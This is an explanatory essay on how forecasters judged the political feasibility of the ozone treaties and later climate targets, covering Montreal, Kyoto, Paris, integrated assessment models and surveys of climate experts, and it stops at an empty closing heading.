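Molina and Rowland published their warning in *Nature* in 1974. They then held a press conference with an American environmental group and called for a boycott and a ban, but only of CFCs in products such as hairspray and deodorant. These sprays caused about half the world's emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the harm they did, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). Manufacturers could replace the CFCs with cheaper propellants, and shoppers could switch to a pump or a roll-on.

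The industry fought back with full-page newspaper advertisements, and one trade magazine suggested that Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents. But in 1975 the household products company SC Johnson switched propellants and advertised the change, and competitors followed. Almost every American manufacturer had switched by 1978, when federal agencies banned non-essential CFC sprays. Canada, Sweden and a few other countries also imposed restrictions, but most of Europe did not. Molina and Rowland got what they asked for in the United States within four years, although no document from the time shows how likely they thought this was.

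The bans did not reduce emissions for long. Andersen, Rockström and colleagues report in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* that emissions stayed level from 1975 to 1984, as producers replaced lost aerosol sales with new uses such as cleaning electronics. Emissions then rose quickly. Meanwhile, the case for further action seemed to weaken when the US National Academy of Sciences suggested in 1982 that the threat was smaller than scientists had believed. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, suspended its research on substitutes after Ronald Reagan became president, according to *DU PONT*, a critical account by Greenpeace.

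According to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, the United Nations Environment Programme adopted a research plan in 1977 and decided in 1981 to draft a treaty. The resulting Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed countries to do research and share information but did not limit any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica had been disappearing every spring.

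### What people thought possible

Negotiations on a protocol, an additional treaty with binding limits, opened in December 1986. By early 1987 the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were calling for cuts that would eventually reach 95%. Talks in Vienna ended in February with little progress. The Austrian chairman, Winfried Lang, told reporters he envisaged a freeze followed by a 20% cut. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, called 20% "simply ridiculous", while a West German delegate said his country was prepared to seek 50%. The New York Times report of the meeting is in a White House file, the Reagan Library's *Stratospheric Ozone V (1 of 12)* (2024).

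The same file contains the Commerce Department's gloomy forecast, which was based on what countries had done so far. The United States had banned CFCs in aerosol sprays years earlier, but Europe still used them. Only six to eight countries had ratified the Vienna Convention by the end of 1986. This record was a sensible place to start, but the department gave too little weight to recent changes. West Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark now wanted strong controls, and DuPont had broken with the rest of the industry the previous September by supporting an international limit.

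The forecasts below cover both what governments would accept and what industry could do.

| Date | Source | Judgement | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1986 | DuPont | Substitutes could be available in volume in about five years, given incentives | In 1989 DuPont planned to start making the main one commercially by the end of 1990 |
| February 1987 | Lang | A freeze, then a 20% cut within three years of signing | In September countries agreed to a freeze, a 20% cut by 1993 and a 50% cut by 1998 |
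| March 1987 | US Commerce Department | "Little prospect" of inducing countries to join that year | 24 countries and the European Community signed six months later |
| 1987 | CFC producers and users | A complete phase-out was not technically or economically feasible | Governments agreed to one in June 1990 |
| March 1988 | DuPont | Phase-out by about 2000 | In November 1992 governments chose 1996 |
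| 1989 | UN technology panel | A cut of more than 95% was possible by 2000, and probably a complete phase-out | As above |
| 1991 | UN technology panel | Virtually all use could end between 1995 and 1997 | As above |

Lang underestimated the size of the cuts but expected the first one too soon. DuPont's first estimate was fairly accurate. Most of the others were too pessimistic, and even the 1989 technology panel expected change to come more slowly than it did.

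Some of these statements may not have been sincere. Companies that sold CFCs had a commercial reason to call them irreplaceable, and the Commerce Department was worried about the cost of new rules to American industry. But some companies acted on their pessimism and suffered for it. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) describes how American car makers planned to wait until 1994 to introduce CFC-free air conditioning, the same year DuPont meant to stop producing CFCs. The government had to ask DuPont to continue for another year so that drivers could get their old systems serviced. If the car makers had privately expected an early phase-out, they would have prepared for it.

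Two demands for an early phase-out looked unreasonable at the time, but anyone who dismissed them as impossible was wrong. In 1986, 79 European and American environmental groups demanded a complete phase-out within ten years, the deadline governments later chose. In 1989 West Germany pressed the rest of the European Community to adopt a deadline of 1995. Falkner calls this "unrealistic", yet the Community's environment ministers adopted it just after the Copenhagen meeting of November 1992. Both were demands rather than forecasts, and the environmental groups may have asked for more than they expected to get.

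None of these forecasts came from Molina, Rowland or their colleagues, so the cases are better evidence about officials and companies than about scientists. Benedick recalled in 2001 that few observers in 1986 and 1987 had thought governments could agree on any strong controls. His recollection fits the documents, although as a negotiator he had some reason to remember the task as nearly hopeless.

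### What governments agreed

The percentages in this table are cuts from 1986 levels in industrial countries. Halons are fire-extinguishing chemicals that also destroy ozone. HCFCs are similar to CFCs but destroy less ozone, and companies used them as temporary substitutes.

| Agreement | CFCs | Halons | Other chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, 1985 | No limits | No limits | No limits |
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from 1989, 20% by 1993, 50% by 1998 | Freeze from 1992 | No limits |
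| London, 1990 | 50% by 1995, phase-out by 2000 | Phase-out by 2000, except essential uses | Carbon tetrachloride by 2000 and methyl chloroform by 2005 (both solvents); a non-binding aim to end HCFCs by 2040 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% by 1994, phase-out by 1996 | Phase-out by 1994 | Both solvents by 1996; nearly all HCFCs by 2020 and the rest by 2030; a freeze on the pesticide methyl bromide |

### Why the United States pushed for a treaty

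The political scientist Peter Haas gives most of the credit to an epistemic community, a network of experts who share causal beliefs and policy aims and are recognised as authorities on a subject. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) he argues that atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers gathered the evidence, took it to governments and CFC manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. Benedick also calls scientists indispensable. He says an international research effort begun in 1984 gave countries with incompatible positions a common body of data.

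Governments with the same evidence chose different policies. Britain opposed strong controls and in 1985 stopped funding the scientists who were measuring ozone losses in Antarctica. An American chemical industry association, which also opposed controls but wanted the question settled, paid for their work instead.

Haas's explanation is also hard to separate from others. A chart of the network he describes, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, includes Rowland and Molina but also Benedick and his superior at the State Department. If the negotiators belonged to the community, their success supports both Haas's theory and Benedick's account, which stresses diplomacy and American leadership.

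American leadership almost collapsed in the spring of 1987. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified records, shows the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, and several agencies trying to weaken the US position. In June the Domestic Policy Council, a White House committee, sent Reagan a list of options. One was to follow the first cut of 20% with a further 30% cut that would take effect automatically unless countries voted to cancel it. The council recorded the views of eleven agencies, and only two supported this option. Reagan chose it anyway, which surprised even insiders.

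Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 June that he did not yet "have the answers", and he approved the State Department's position six days later. Benedick credits George Shultz, the secretary of state, with changing Reagan's mind. Lee Thomas, then head of the EPA, told TIME that Reagan's support grew when it became clear that business was in favour and that substitutes would have a market. No known document shows which of these mattered most.

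In May, Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers had also estimated that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits about 100 times the costs. The further 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives and also seemed worthwhile. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, concludes that such economic arguments played a significant role in the decision to lead. The council had started out sceptical of regulation, which made its support more persuasive. But the United States was already demanding deep cuts months before the economists finished, so their figures help to explain why the policy survived, not how it originated.

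The law gave the administration another reason to want a treaty. If the talks failed, Congress or the courts might force the EPA to restrict CFCs in the United States alone. American companies would then bear the costs while foreign competitors kept making and using CFCs, and the ozone layer would still be in danger. Officials were therefore comparing a treaty with unilateral regulation, not with no regulation. A forecaster in another country could easily have missed this feature of American politics.

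None of this explains why the Europeans and Japanese gave way. IISD cites the view that American pressure pushed them to agree, and West Germany was also pressing for stronger controls within the European Community. The evidence for American leadership shows what the United States wanted more clearly than how it influenced other governments.

### What the ozone hole changed

The ozone hole was alarming, but in 1987 nobody had proved that CFCs caused it. Benedick says the case for controls rested on computer projections, which had changed with each refinement, and that measurements did not yet show the losses the theory predicted outside the polar regions. The Domestic Policy Council's paper for Reagan discussed models and skin cancer as far ahead as 2165, but did not mention Antarctica. This evidence casts doubt on the popular account, repeated in the New Statesman (2012), that scientists'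 arguments failed and politicians acted after the discovery of the hole caused an outcry.

There is also little sign of an outcry in the United States. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* cites an American poll from the winter after the signing in which ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems. The article also cites sparse newspaper coverage between 1977 and 1985, but most of that period was before the discovery, so the coverage cannot show how people reacted to it.

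The hole probably influenced the talks in less direct ways. Scientists had not predicted it, which made it harder to argue that governments could safely wait for better models. It also helped campaigners, who criticized fast-food chains for using foam packaging made with CFCs. According to a newsletter by Montague, a DuPont spokesman gave the Antarctic losses as one reason for the company's change of position. The company's formal statement cited the renewed growth in CFC use and did not mention the losses. The negotiations would probably have gone ahead without the discovery, since the Vienna Convention had already provided the framework, but it is less certain that they would have produced a 50% cut.

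The discovery of the ozone hole had a clearer effect after 1987. In March 1988 scientists proved that CFCs were responsible for the hole, and a NASA panel published findings that raised doubts about whether the Montreal cuts were enough. Within weeks, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

### DuPont and the search for substitutes

One common explanation for the treaty is that DuPont already had a substitute and wanted governments to create a market for it. This is partly true. In 1976 DuPont identified HFC-134a, a chemical that contains no chlorine, as a possible replacement, and in 1980 it patented a way to make it. It spent about $70 million researching substitutes in the late 1970s. The head of its CFC division said in 1988 that there was "an opportunity for a billion-pound market out there".

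In 1986 DuPont did not have a substitute ready to sell. It said that September that companies would need roughly five years to test substitutes for toxicity, build factories and redesign equipment, and that neither the market nor regulators had given them a reason to start. It supported a limit on emissions, not a phase-out. The Commerce Department called HFC-134a a "mysterious substance" and said that the EPA's plans depended precariously on it. Even after DuPont decided to stop making CFCs, company officials told the Los Angeles Times that alternatives for refrigeration and other key uses were at least five years away (*Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*).

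The political scientist Karen Litfin described a chicken-and-egg problem in which companies would not develop substitutes without regulation, but many people would not support regulation without the promise of substitutes. The Montreal Protocol helped break this deadlock because a 50% cut was small enough for industry to accept and large enough to make research worthwhile. DuPont spent more than $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989.

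The timing suggests that DuPont's position made the 1987 treaty easier to reach, but that the company's later decisions mattered more. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs* (1988), Joseph Glas, who ran its CFC business, committed the company to phasing out CFCs completely by the turn of the century. Falkner argues that this split the industry and made it easier for governments to consider the same goal. DuPont could afford the change because CFCs brought in only 2% of its revenue.

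Companies that used CFCs surprised forecasters even more. Electronics manufacturers had insisted that they could not do without CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning circuit boards, and chemical companies agreed that it would be especially hard to replace. But AT&T and a partner announced an alternative in 1988, and other firms changed their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992. The forecasters had looked for another chemical with the same properties and given less thought to whether users could avoid needing one.

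### Panels of engineers

Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, emphasizes how governments learned about this progress. In 1988 Mostafa Tolba, the head of the United Nations Environment Programme, set up expert panels to advise the countries that had joined the Protocol. The technology panel included engineers from companies and armed forces that used the chemicals. They could judge which uses had already been replaced, which were about to change and which had no alternative, so lobbyists could no longer simply declare a use essential.

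The experts found, for example, that 90% of halon emissions came from testing firefighting equipment and training people to use it, and that water sprinklers could safely protect most electronics. Governments then agreed to end halon production by 1994, two years before CFC production.

The panels cannot explain the 1987 agreement, because they did not yet exist. Their influence on the 1990 London agreement is uncertain, since the largest producers had already promised to stop making CFCs. Falkner says the 1989 assessment confirmed what people in the industry already knew. The panels more plausibly influenced the Copenhagen agreement, in which governments chose a phase-out date in the middle of the range given by the 1991 assessment. But a year before that meeting, DuPont had moved its own deadline up to 1996 because new findings showed that the ozone layer was thinning faster than expected,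 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991).

Tolba had also favoured experts from organisations that were trying to phase out the chemicals. This could have made the panels too optimistic, but industry moved about as fast as they predicted, or faster.

### Rules that made tightening easier

The aerosol bans of the 1970s show that a modest first step does not always lead to a second, since emissions began to rise again within a decade. The Montreal Protocol was also a modest first step, but its negotiators expected to revise it and wrote the procedure for doing so into the treaty.

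The Montreal Protocol's negotiators scheduled regular reviews of the science and technology. Countries could speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list through an "adjustment", which a sufficiently large majority could adopt for everyone without another round of ratification. Adding a new chemical required an amendment, which each country had to ratify. The second cut would go ahead unless two-thirds of the countries voting chose to cancel it, so disagreement or delay would leave it in place. If 30 countries voted, the cut's supporters would need only 11 votes to keep it, rather than the 16 they would need under the majority vote that most of Reagan's agencies wanted.

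Restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty gave governments a reason to join. Without them, a country could have stayed out, attracted CFC factories and sold their products to everyone else. The Commerce Department warned that identifying every imported product with CFC parts "borders on the impossible", but countries could more easily stop trade in the chemicals themselves. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues argue that these barriers gave the Protocol immediate force, because almost all the large producers had signed. They also point out that multinational companies owned many of the factories using CFCs in poorer countries. In Thailand, such companies used 80% or 90% of the ozone-depleting solvents to make goods for export. These firms had to satisfy customers and head offices in countries that had joined, so the trade rules were probably not the only reason they changed.

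Poorer countries had done little to cause ozone depletion and could not easily pay to solve it. The 1987 treaty gave them ten extra years to make the cuts, but some of the largest, including China and India, stayed out. In London in 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the additional cost of switching to other chemicals for developing countries that use less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled ones per person a year. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the Protocol, which many people now cite as a model for climate policy.

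## Climate targets and the study of their feasibility, 1985–2026

In June 1988, nine months after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a conference in Toronto called on the world to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 20% from their 1988 level by 2005. Emissions from fossil fuels and cement were then about 22 billion tonnes a year, so meeting the goal meant cutting them to less than 18 billion. Emissions in 2005 were almost 30 billion tonnes, about a third above the 1988 level. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of researchers who track emissions, estimates about 38 billion tonnes for 2025. Repeated failures to meet such targets eventually led researchers to try to measure political feasibility directly.

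### From Villach to Toronto

In 1983 the US National Research Council advised against early action on carbon dioxide, partly for political reasons. It argued that controls would work only if the major nations negotiated a global policy, and that few environmental pacts had succeeded. It took an outside view, citing whaling, acid rain and the ozone layer as evidence that even modest progress took decades. The council was too pessimistic about the ozone layer, since governments agreed to limit CFCs four years later, but its doubts about carbon dioxide have held up well.

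In October 1985, 89 scientists from 29 countries met in Villach, Austria, at the invitation of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) and two other international bodies. They attended as individuals, so they did not have to defend their governments' positions. In earlier assessments, scientists had mostly asked for more research, but the Villach group told governments that energy policy could strongly affect future warming and that a treaty might be necessary.

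The advice had changed more than the science. The participants were struck by estimates that methane, CFCs and other gases, together with carbon dioxide, would bring the equivalent of doubled carbon dioxide by about 2030, decades earlier than carbon dioxide alone. They also had a new political precedent in the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which governments had signed in March. Thomas Malone, an American geophysicist who had urged Congress to be cautious in 1984, changed his mind at Villach and called for work to begin on a climate convention.

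Some of the same scientists held two smaller workshops in 1987 to turn this advice into numbers. They started from how fast the climate could warm without serious harm to ecosystems, rather than from what governments would accept, and used the speed at which tree species can migrate as one guide. They settled on a limit of 0.1°C per decade, which would mean cutting carbon dioxide emissions by up to two-thirds.

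The World Conference on the Changing Atmosphere (1988) brought more than 300 scientists and policy makers from 46 countries to Toronto. They estimated that stabilising the concentration of carbon dioxide would take emissions cuts of more than 50%, so their "initial global goal" of a 20% cut was already a compromise. About half of the 20% would come from using energy more efficiently and half from changing the energy supply. They called these targets "challenging" but didn't estimate how likely governments were to meet them. They also recommended a detailed study of what the targets would involve, so they chose the number before anyone had worked out how to reach it.

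The conference made several other demands, and some of them did much better.

| Demand in June 1988 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Revise the Montreal Protocol in 1990 to end nearly all CFC emissions by 2000 | Governments agreed in 1990 to a phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 moved it to 1996 |
| Have a climate convention ready to consider in 1992 | 154 countries signed one in June 1992 |
| Create a World Atmosphere Fund, paid for partly by a levy on fossil fuels in industrial countries | Governments set up a fund for environmental projects, but no such levy |
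| Cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 20% by 2005 | Emissions rose by about a third |

The same people made all four demands at the same meeting, so their general political skill cannot explain the different results. Governments could sign a convention without limiting anything, and companies were already developing substitutes for CFCs. The two demands that failed would have raised the price of energy or restricted its use.

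### Where the ozone analogy failed

The ozone treaties were an obvious model for a climate agreement, and UNEP, which had organised the ozone negotiations, wanted to repeat its success. According to a United Nations document, leaders at the 1989 Economic Summit wanted a framework convention on climate to which governments could later add protocols with concrete commitments. Governments had followed the same sequence for ozone, with the Vienna Convention and then the Montreal Protocol.

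The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, lists seven similarities between ozone depletion and climate change. In both, for example, gases from many countries stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, rich countries caused most of the early damage, and no country can solve the problem alone. The comparison has remained popular. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) responded to an editorial which argued that the world could solve climate change because it had solved the ozone problem, accepting most of the editorial but saying it missed the key differences.

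Those differences were large. A small number of chemical companies made CFCs, whereas almost every household, farm and factory depended on fossil fuels. DuPont could afford to give up CFCs and expected to sell the substitutes, but a coal company had nothing else to sell. In 1988 no low-carbon source of energy could replace coal and oil cheaply in most uses. Some people even expected to gain from warming. Hecht and Tirpak recall in *Framework Agreement on Climate Change* that the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko thought warming would help Russian farming and called efforts to reduce emissions "a crime against humanity".

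Sunstein considers the most important difference between the Montreal Protocol and the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, to be their costs and benefits to the United States. American officials believed the Montreal Protocol would bring their country benefits far greater than its costs, even if no other country complied. The best-known economic studies of the Kyoto Protocol found that the United States would lose money even if every country complied.

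Suppose each of ten similar countries can make an emissions cut that costs it 3 and brings every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all ten cut, each gains 10 and pays 3, for a net gain of 7. But a country that acts alone pays 3 to gain 1, so it does better by letting the others act. If a treaty requires only two of the ten to cut, each of those two pays 3 to gain 2 and is worse off than with no treaty. The United States was in a different position on CFCs because its own cut brought it more benefit than it cost.

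The comparison explains why the ozone treaty survived scrutiny in Washington and the climate treaty did not, but not why American negotiators first sought deep cuts in CFCs. Most of the differences were visible in 1988, when anyone could have counted the users of fossil fuels or asked what would replace coal.

### Rio and Kyoto

American officials were divided over the Villach scientists' call for a treaty. The Department of Energy thought the scientists' report inadequate because government officials had not prepared it. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department favoured a convention. The agencies agreed on a scientific assessment run by governments, which became the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Hecht and Tirpak, who were both agency officials, write that some departments saw the panel as a way to "buy time". Instead, the panel's first report in 1990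 prompted governments to start negotiating.

European governments wanted binding targets and dates, as in the Montreal Protocol. The United States refused, largely because economic models predicted high costs. The convention that governments signed in Rio de Janeiro in 1992 therefore contained only a non-binding aim to return emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The US Senate approved it within four months. President Clinton adopted the aim as a national goal in 1993, but American emissions in 2000 were more than 10% above the 1990 level.

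The next round of talks was meant to produce binding limits for industrial countries alone. In February 1997 more than 2,000 economists signed a statement saying that the United States could slow climate change without lowering living standards if it used carbon taxes or tradable permits. In July the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution against signing any treaty that limited industrial countries' emissions without setting limits for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy.

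Less than five months later, negotiators in Kyoto adopted a treaty on terms the Senate had rejected. Industrial countries agreed to reduce their emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels on average between 2008 and 2012, and developing countries accepted no limits. The negotiators took some of the economists' advice by allowing countries to trade permits. The Clinton administration predicted low costs in its studies, but Sunstein reports that even some executive branch officials did not believe those predictions. The administration signed the treaty but never sent it to the Senate. President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in March 2001, citing the Senate's 95–0 vote.

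American ratification was therefore infeasible for a reason anyone could have seen. The administration seems to have known this, since it said it would not submit the treaty until important developing countries agreed to take part. Economists outside government also had doubts. In *Benefits & Costs of Kyoto*, Shogren (1999) compared the task to turning a battleship sharply with a third of the crew on board, and called it "Improbable, but doable".

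People who then dismissed the Kyoto Protocol were too pessimistic. It came into force in 2005 after Russia ratified it. In 2007 Sunstein expected widespread non-compliance, but in 2016 Igor Shishlov and colleagues found from the final figures that all 36 participating countries had fully complied, nine of them only by using the treaty's trading mechanisms. The collapse of heavy industry in Eastern Europe and the 2008 recession made compliance much easier, and Canada withdrew when it was about to miss its target.

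### Copenhagen and Paris

Many scientists and European governments hoped that a summit in Copenhagen in December 2009 would produce a binding successor to the Kyoto Protocol that included the United States and China. Researchers who attended a scientific congress there in March were less hopeful in private. Of the 261 who replied to a Guardian survey, about 60% thought it was still technically and economically possible to keep warming below 2°C, but 86% did not expect it to happen.

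The summit ended with a short accord that endorsed the 2°C limit and invited countries to choose their own targets for 2020. The conference only "took note" of it. The accord provided the basis for the Paris Agreement of 2015, although the outcome looked like a disaster at the time. Under the Paris Agreement, almost every country submits its own target and is supposed to strengthen it every five years. Because these targets were not legally binding, President Obama could join without a vote in the Senate.

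The negotiators had thus avoided the constraint that stopped Kyoto, but a president can easily leave an agreement that a predecessor joined alone. The United States withdrew in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and withdrew again in January 2026.

The Paris Agreement set voluntary targets instead of the common carbon price that many economists had recommended. James Hansen, the NASA scientist whose 1988 Senate testimony had made global warming front-page news, called the agreement a fraud because it lacked such a price. But a global carbon price would have met more resistance than voluntary targets, and no comparable group of governments has come close to adopting one.

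Small island states also persuaded the conference to mention a stricter limit of 1.5°C. Researchers had published few studies of how to meet it, so governments asked the IPCC for a report. The panel concluded in 2018 that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall to about 45% below their 2010 level by 2030.

### How models came to call a pathway feasible

That figure came from integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, the energy system, land use and the climate together. A modeller usually sets a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that the world can still emit before it passes a temperature limit. The model then looks for the cheapest way to supply energy and food within that budget. In simplified form, it minimises

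Σ *Cₜ* / (1 + *r*)ᵗ, subject to Σ *Eₜ* ≤ *B*,

where *Cₜ* is the cost in year *t*, *r* is the rate at which the model discounts future costs, *Eₜ* is emissions in year *t* and *B* is the budget. Other constraints limit such things as the growth of wind power or the land available for energy crops. If the computer finds a solution, modellers call the pathway feasible. If it finds none, they call the target infeasible.

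"Feasible" here means that a solution exists under the model's assumptions, most of which concern technology, costs and physics. The model typically reduces emissions by applying a carbon price, which may reach hundreds of dollars a tonne, and it does not include political opposition to that price. Keywan Riahi and other modellers warned in 2015 that political and social concerns might make such solutions unattainable in the real world. Readers of summaries and news reports could easily miss the warning.

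Jewell and Cherp say the relationship between modellers and governments added to the confusion. Governments chose a target, modellers looked for ways to meet it, and governments then cited the results as evidence that the target was achievable. When critics objected, some modellers replied that policy makers were better judges of what was politically possible. But a minister who sets a goal for 2050 does not control later governments, foreign parliaments or the companies that would have to build the equipment.

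Modellers also had reasons not to study feasibility further. They worked closely with the officials who used their scenarios, and a serious study might have concluded that the official target was out of reach. They mostly refused to assign probabilities to scenarios, arguing that social science offers no repeated experiments from which to calculate them. Readers therefore had hundreds of scenarios and no guidance on which were likely.

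When critics attacked one doubtful assumption, modellers could replace it with another. Many pathways to 1.5°C relied on removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century. In 2018 Arnulf Grubler and colleagues produced a pathway that needed no removal except by new forests. It assumed instead that people all over the world would quickly adopt the most efficient practices available, and sceptics then asked who would bring that about.

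The IPCC tried to address such doubts by scoring each measure on six dimensions, including economics, technology and institutions. The scores were easy to read but hard to compare. In one assessment, electric cars faced problems of public acceptance and solar power did not, but the underlying studies had probably defined and measured acceptance differently. Adding up the scores was even harder because nobody knew how much weight to give each problem.

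### Costs and capacities

Jesse Jenkins's 2014 study of the carbon price that Americans would tolerate was much more precise because it covered one policy in one country. The tolerable price was far below the damage from emissions, which implied that the United States should use other policies as well. Events before and after the study mostly support this. A bill to cap emissions and trade permits failed in the Senate in 2010, and voters in Washington State rejected carbon taxes in 2016 and 2018. The major climate law that Congress passed in 2022 offered subsidies and tax credits instead, though Congress cut many of these back in 2025.

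In their 2019 article, Jewell and Cherp applied similar reasoning to the whole 1.5°C target. Models usually add up costs for the world or a large region, but politicians care about what they and their voters would lose, such as jobs. Some governments can bear these losses much better than others. Sweden can tax carbon more easily than Indonesia, for example, because its electricity is already clean and its people spend a smaller share of their income on energy.

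Coal power is an example of how to turn this into a feasibility space. The first step is to define the action precisely. In most scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C, the use of coal power without carbon capture falls steeply by 2030 and reaches zero by about 2050. The second step is to find similar past cases. Jewell and colleagues used the Powering Past Coal Alliance, a group of governments that had promised to phase out coal plants without carbon capture, and then measured what closing the plants would cost each country and how well its government could bear that cost.

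| | Age of coal plants | Coal's share of electricity | Capacity to bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical alliance member | Over 35 years | Under 20% | High income and a relatively transparent government |
| Germany | Relatively young | Large | High income; the government offered upward of €40 billion to affected regions |
| China | 12 years on average | About 70% | Lower income and a less transparent government |

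The countries that have promised to give up coal mostly have low costs of doing so and high capacity. Germany's costs were high, but it could afford to compensate the losers. These cases mark the limit of what governments have so far been willing to promise. China, which had almost half the world's coal power, is well beyond that limit, as are Vietnam and Indonesia. The alliance's early promises covered less than 1% of the emissions expected from existing coal plants.

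Countries can cross the line. Pakistan built a nuclear power plant when its economy was about a quarter of the size usually needed, because it feared India's bomb programme. The line also moves as alternatives get cheaper and countries get richer. South Korea joined the alliance in November 2025, when it still got about 30% of its electricity from coal. The method therefore helps rank proposals by difficulty but cannot rule one out. It also counts a promise as a success, although a later government may break it.

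Jewell and Cherp concluded that solutions already in wide use would probably become feasible in most countries, but almost certainly not within the one or two decades left. So far they have been right. In 2024 the average temperature for a calendar year exceeded 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels for the first time, and in 2025 UNEP expected the long-term average to do so within a decade. But this was not hard to predict by 2019, because the IPCC had calculated in 2018 that emissions at the current rate would use up the remaining carbon budget in 10 to 14 years, and emissions were still rising.

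### Adding institutions to the models

Researchers have since tried to build political limits into the models. Christoph Bertram and colleagues (2024) first ran several models in the usual way, and the most ambitious pathways had about a 50% chance of keeping peak warming below 1.6°C. They then added limits on how fast countries could act, including slower cuts where governments were less effective. That chance fell to between 5% and 45%, depending on the model and the limits. Weak institutions reduced it more than technical or geological constraints did.

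*Feasibility concerns* (2024), a Nature Climate Change editorial on this work, also discusses a study of carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide at power plants and factories and buries it. Tsimafei Kazlou and colleagues compared the growth in carbon capture assumed in models with the past growth of wind power, nuclear power and other technologies that depended on government support. They also took into account that companies had cancelled most of their earlier carbon capture projects. Only about 10% of the pathways that met the Paris goals stayed within the limits suggested by this record.

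A more radical approach replaces fixed limits with simulated politics. *Political feasibility constraints global mitigation pathways*, a preprint, describes a model with 57 regions, each with a government and 1,000 households. The households vote according to how much they worry about the climate, value the future and care about people elsewhere. Governments have to satisfy them while negotiating with one another. In this model, the world meets the Paris targets only with extreme and rare combinations of attitudes, and early opposition can keep a region's policies weak even after the damage becomes obvious.

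Such results depend heavily on the rules that the modellers choose for voters and governments. Nobody can yet check them against a long record of elections and climate policies, so the range "5% to 45%" looks more precise than it is. The models are still an improvement on those that assumed universal cooperation, because readers can now see what difference that assumption makes.

### What climate scientists expect

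Scientists who advocate a target do not necessarily expect the world to meet it. The Guardian's 2009 survey was an early sign of this, and three later surveys of IPCC authors suggest the same. *Nature* published one in 2021, and the Guardian carried out another in 2024. *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* (Wynes et al., 2024) reports the third, which is the most careful.

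| Survey | Replies | Expected warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nature, 2021 | 92 | 60% expected at least 3°C; 4% expected the world to meet the 1.5°C limit |
| Wynes and colleagues, 2024 | 211 | 86% expected more than 2°C; the median estimate was 2.7°C |
| The Guardian, 2024 | 380 | 77% expected at least 2.5°C; 6% expected the world to meet the 1.5°C limit |

These estimates are close to UNEP's 2025 projection of 2.8°C under current policies. The respondents to Wynes and colleagues were not pessimistic about everything, and most thought the world would probably reach net zero carbon dioxide emissions in the second half of the century. They also tended to assume that their colleagues agreed with them, so those with extreme views thought themselves closer to the average than they were. (Members of the public make a related mistake about how many other people support climate policy.)

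The IPCC does not forecast policy, and a scientist can consistently support a limit of 1.5°C, believe it technically possible and expect governments to exceed it. It would therefore be unfair to call these scientists dishonest. But the surveys show that scientists' public support for a target reveals little about whether they expect it to be met. The same was probably true of many participants in the 1988 Toronto conference, though nobody surveyed their expectations.

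The surveys are weaker evidence of what will happen. More than half of the people whom Nature and the Guardian approached did not reply, and those with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. Many IPCC authors study oceans, ice or clouds and have no special knowledge of politics. *How to win friends and influence people* (Stoutenborough, Bromley-Trujillo and Vedlitz, 2015) cites an earlier survey in which most American climate scientists said that they and officials rarely contacted each other.

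### Solar power and other pessimistic errors

Experts have also underestimated what was possible. In 2012 the International Energy Agency published a central scenario in which the world would have just over 600 gigawatts of solar power in 2035. The world passed that level by about 2020 and had more than 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024. The agency said its scenario was based on policies governments had announced and was not a forecast, but many readers used it as one.

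Other forecasters made the same mistake. In 2021 Jing Meng and colleagues compared past forecasts of energy costs with the actual costs in 2019. Forecasts by experts and forecasts from statistical methods both underestimated progress in almost every technology studied. The experts did worse, because the actual cost more often fell outside the range they had thought likely. Forecasters had made the opposite mistake with nuclear power, expecting it to grow much faster than it did.

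Past cases can also mislead, as they did with solar power. In another 2021 study, Cherp, Jewell and colleagues found that in countries where solar growth had already peaked, the peak was typically 0.6% of total electricity supply a year. Half of the scenarios that met the 1.5°C limit needed the whole world to exceed 1.4%, which looked very difficult. In 2024 solar generation grew by about 1.5% of the world's electricity supply, according to the energy think tank Ember. The countries past their peak had bought panels when they were expensive, and the price had since fallen sharply.

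Cheap solar panels made it easier for governments to promise emissions cuts, and created companies and workers who wanted those promises kept. Forecasters who treated public resistance as fixed therefore also missed some of the political change. In a 2009 Guardian survey, many researchers thought warming of 4 or 5°C by 2100 was more likely than 2°C. That now looks too pessimistic if current policies continue, although most of the century remains.

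### Do missed targets still help?

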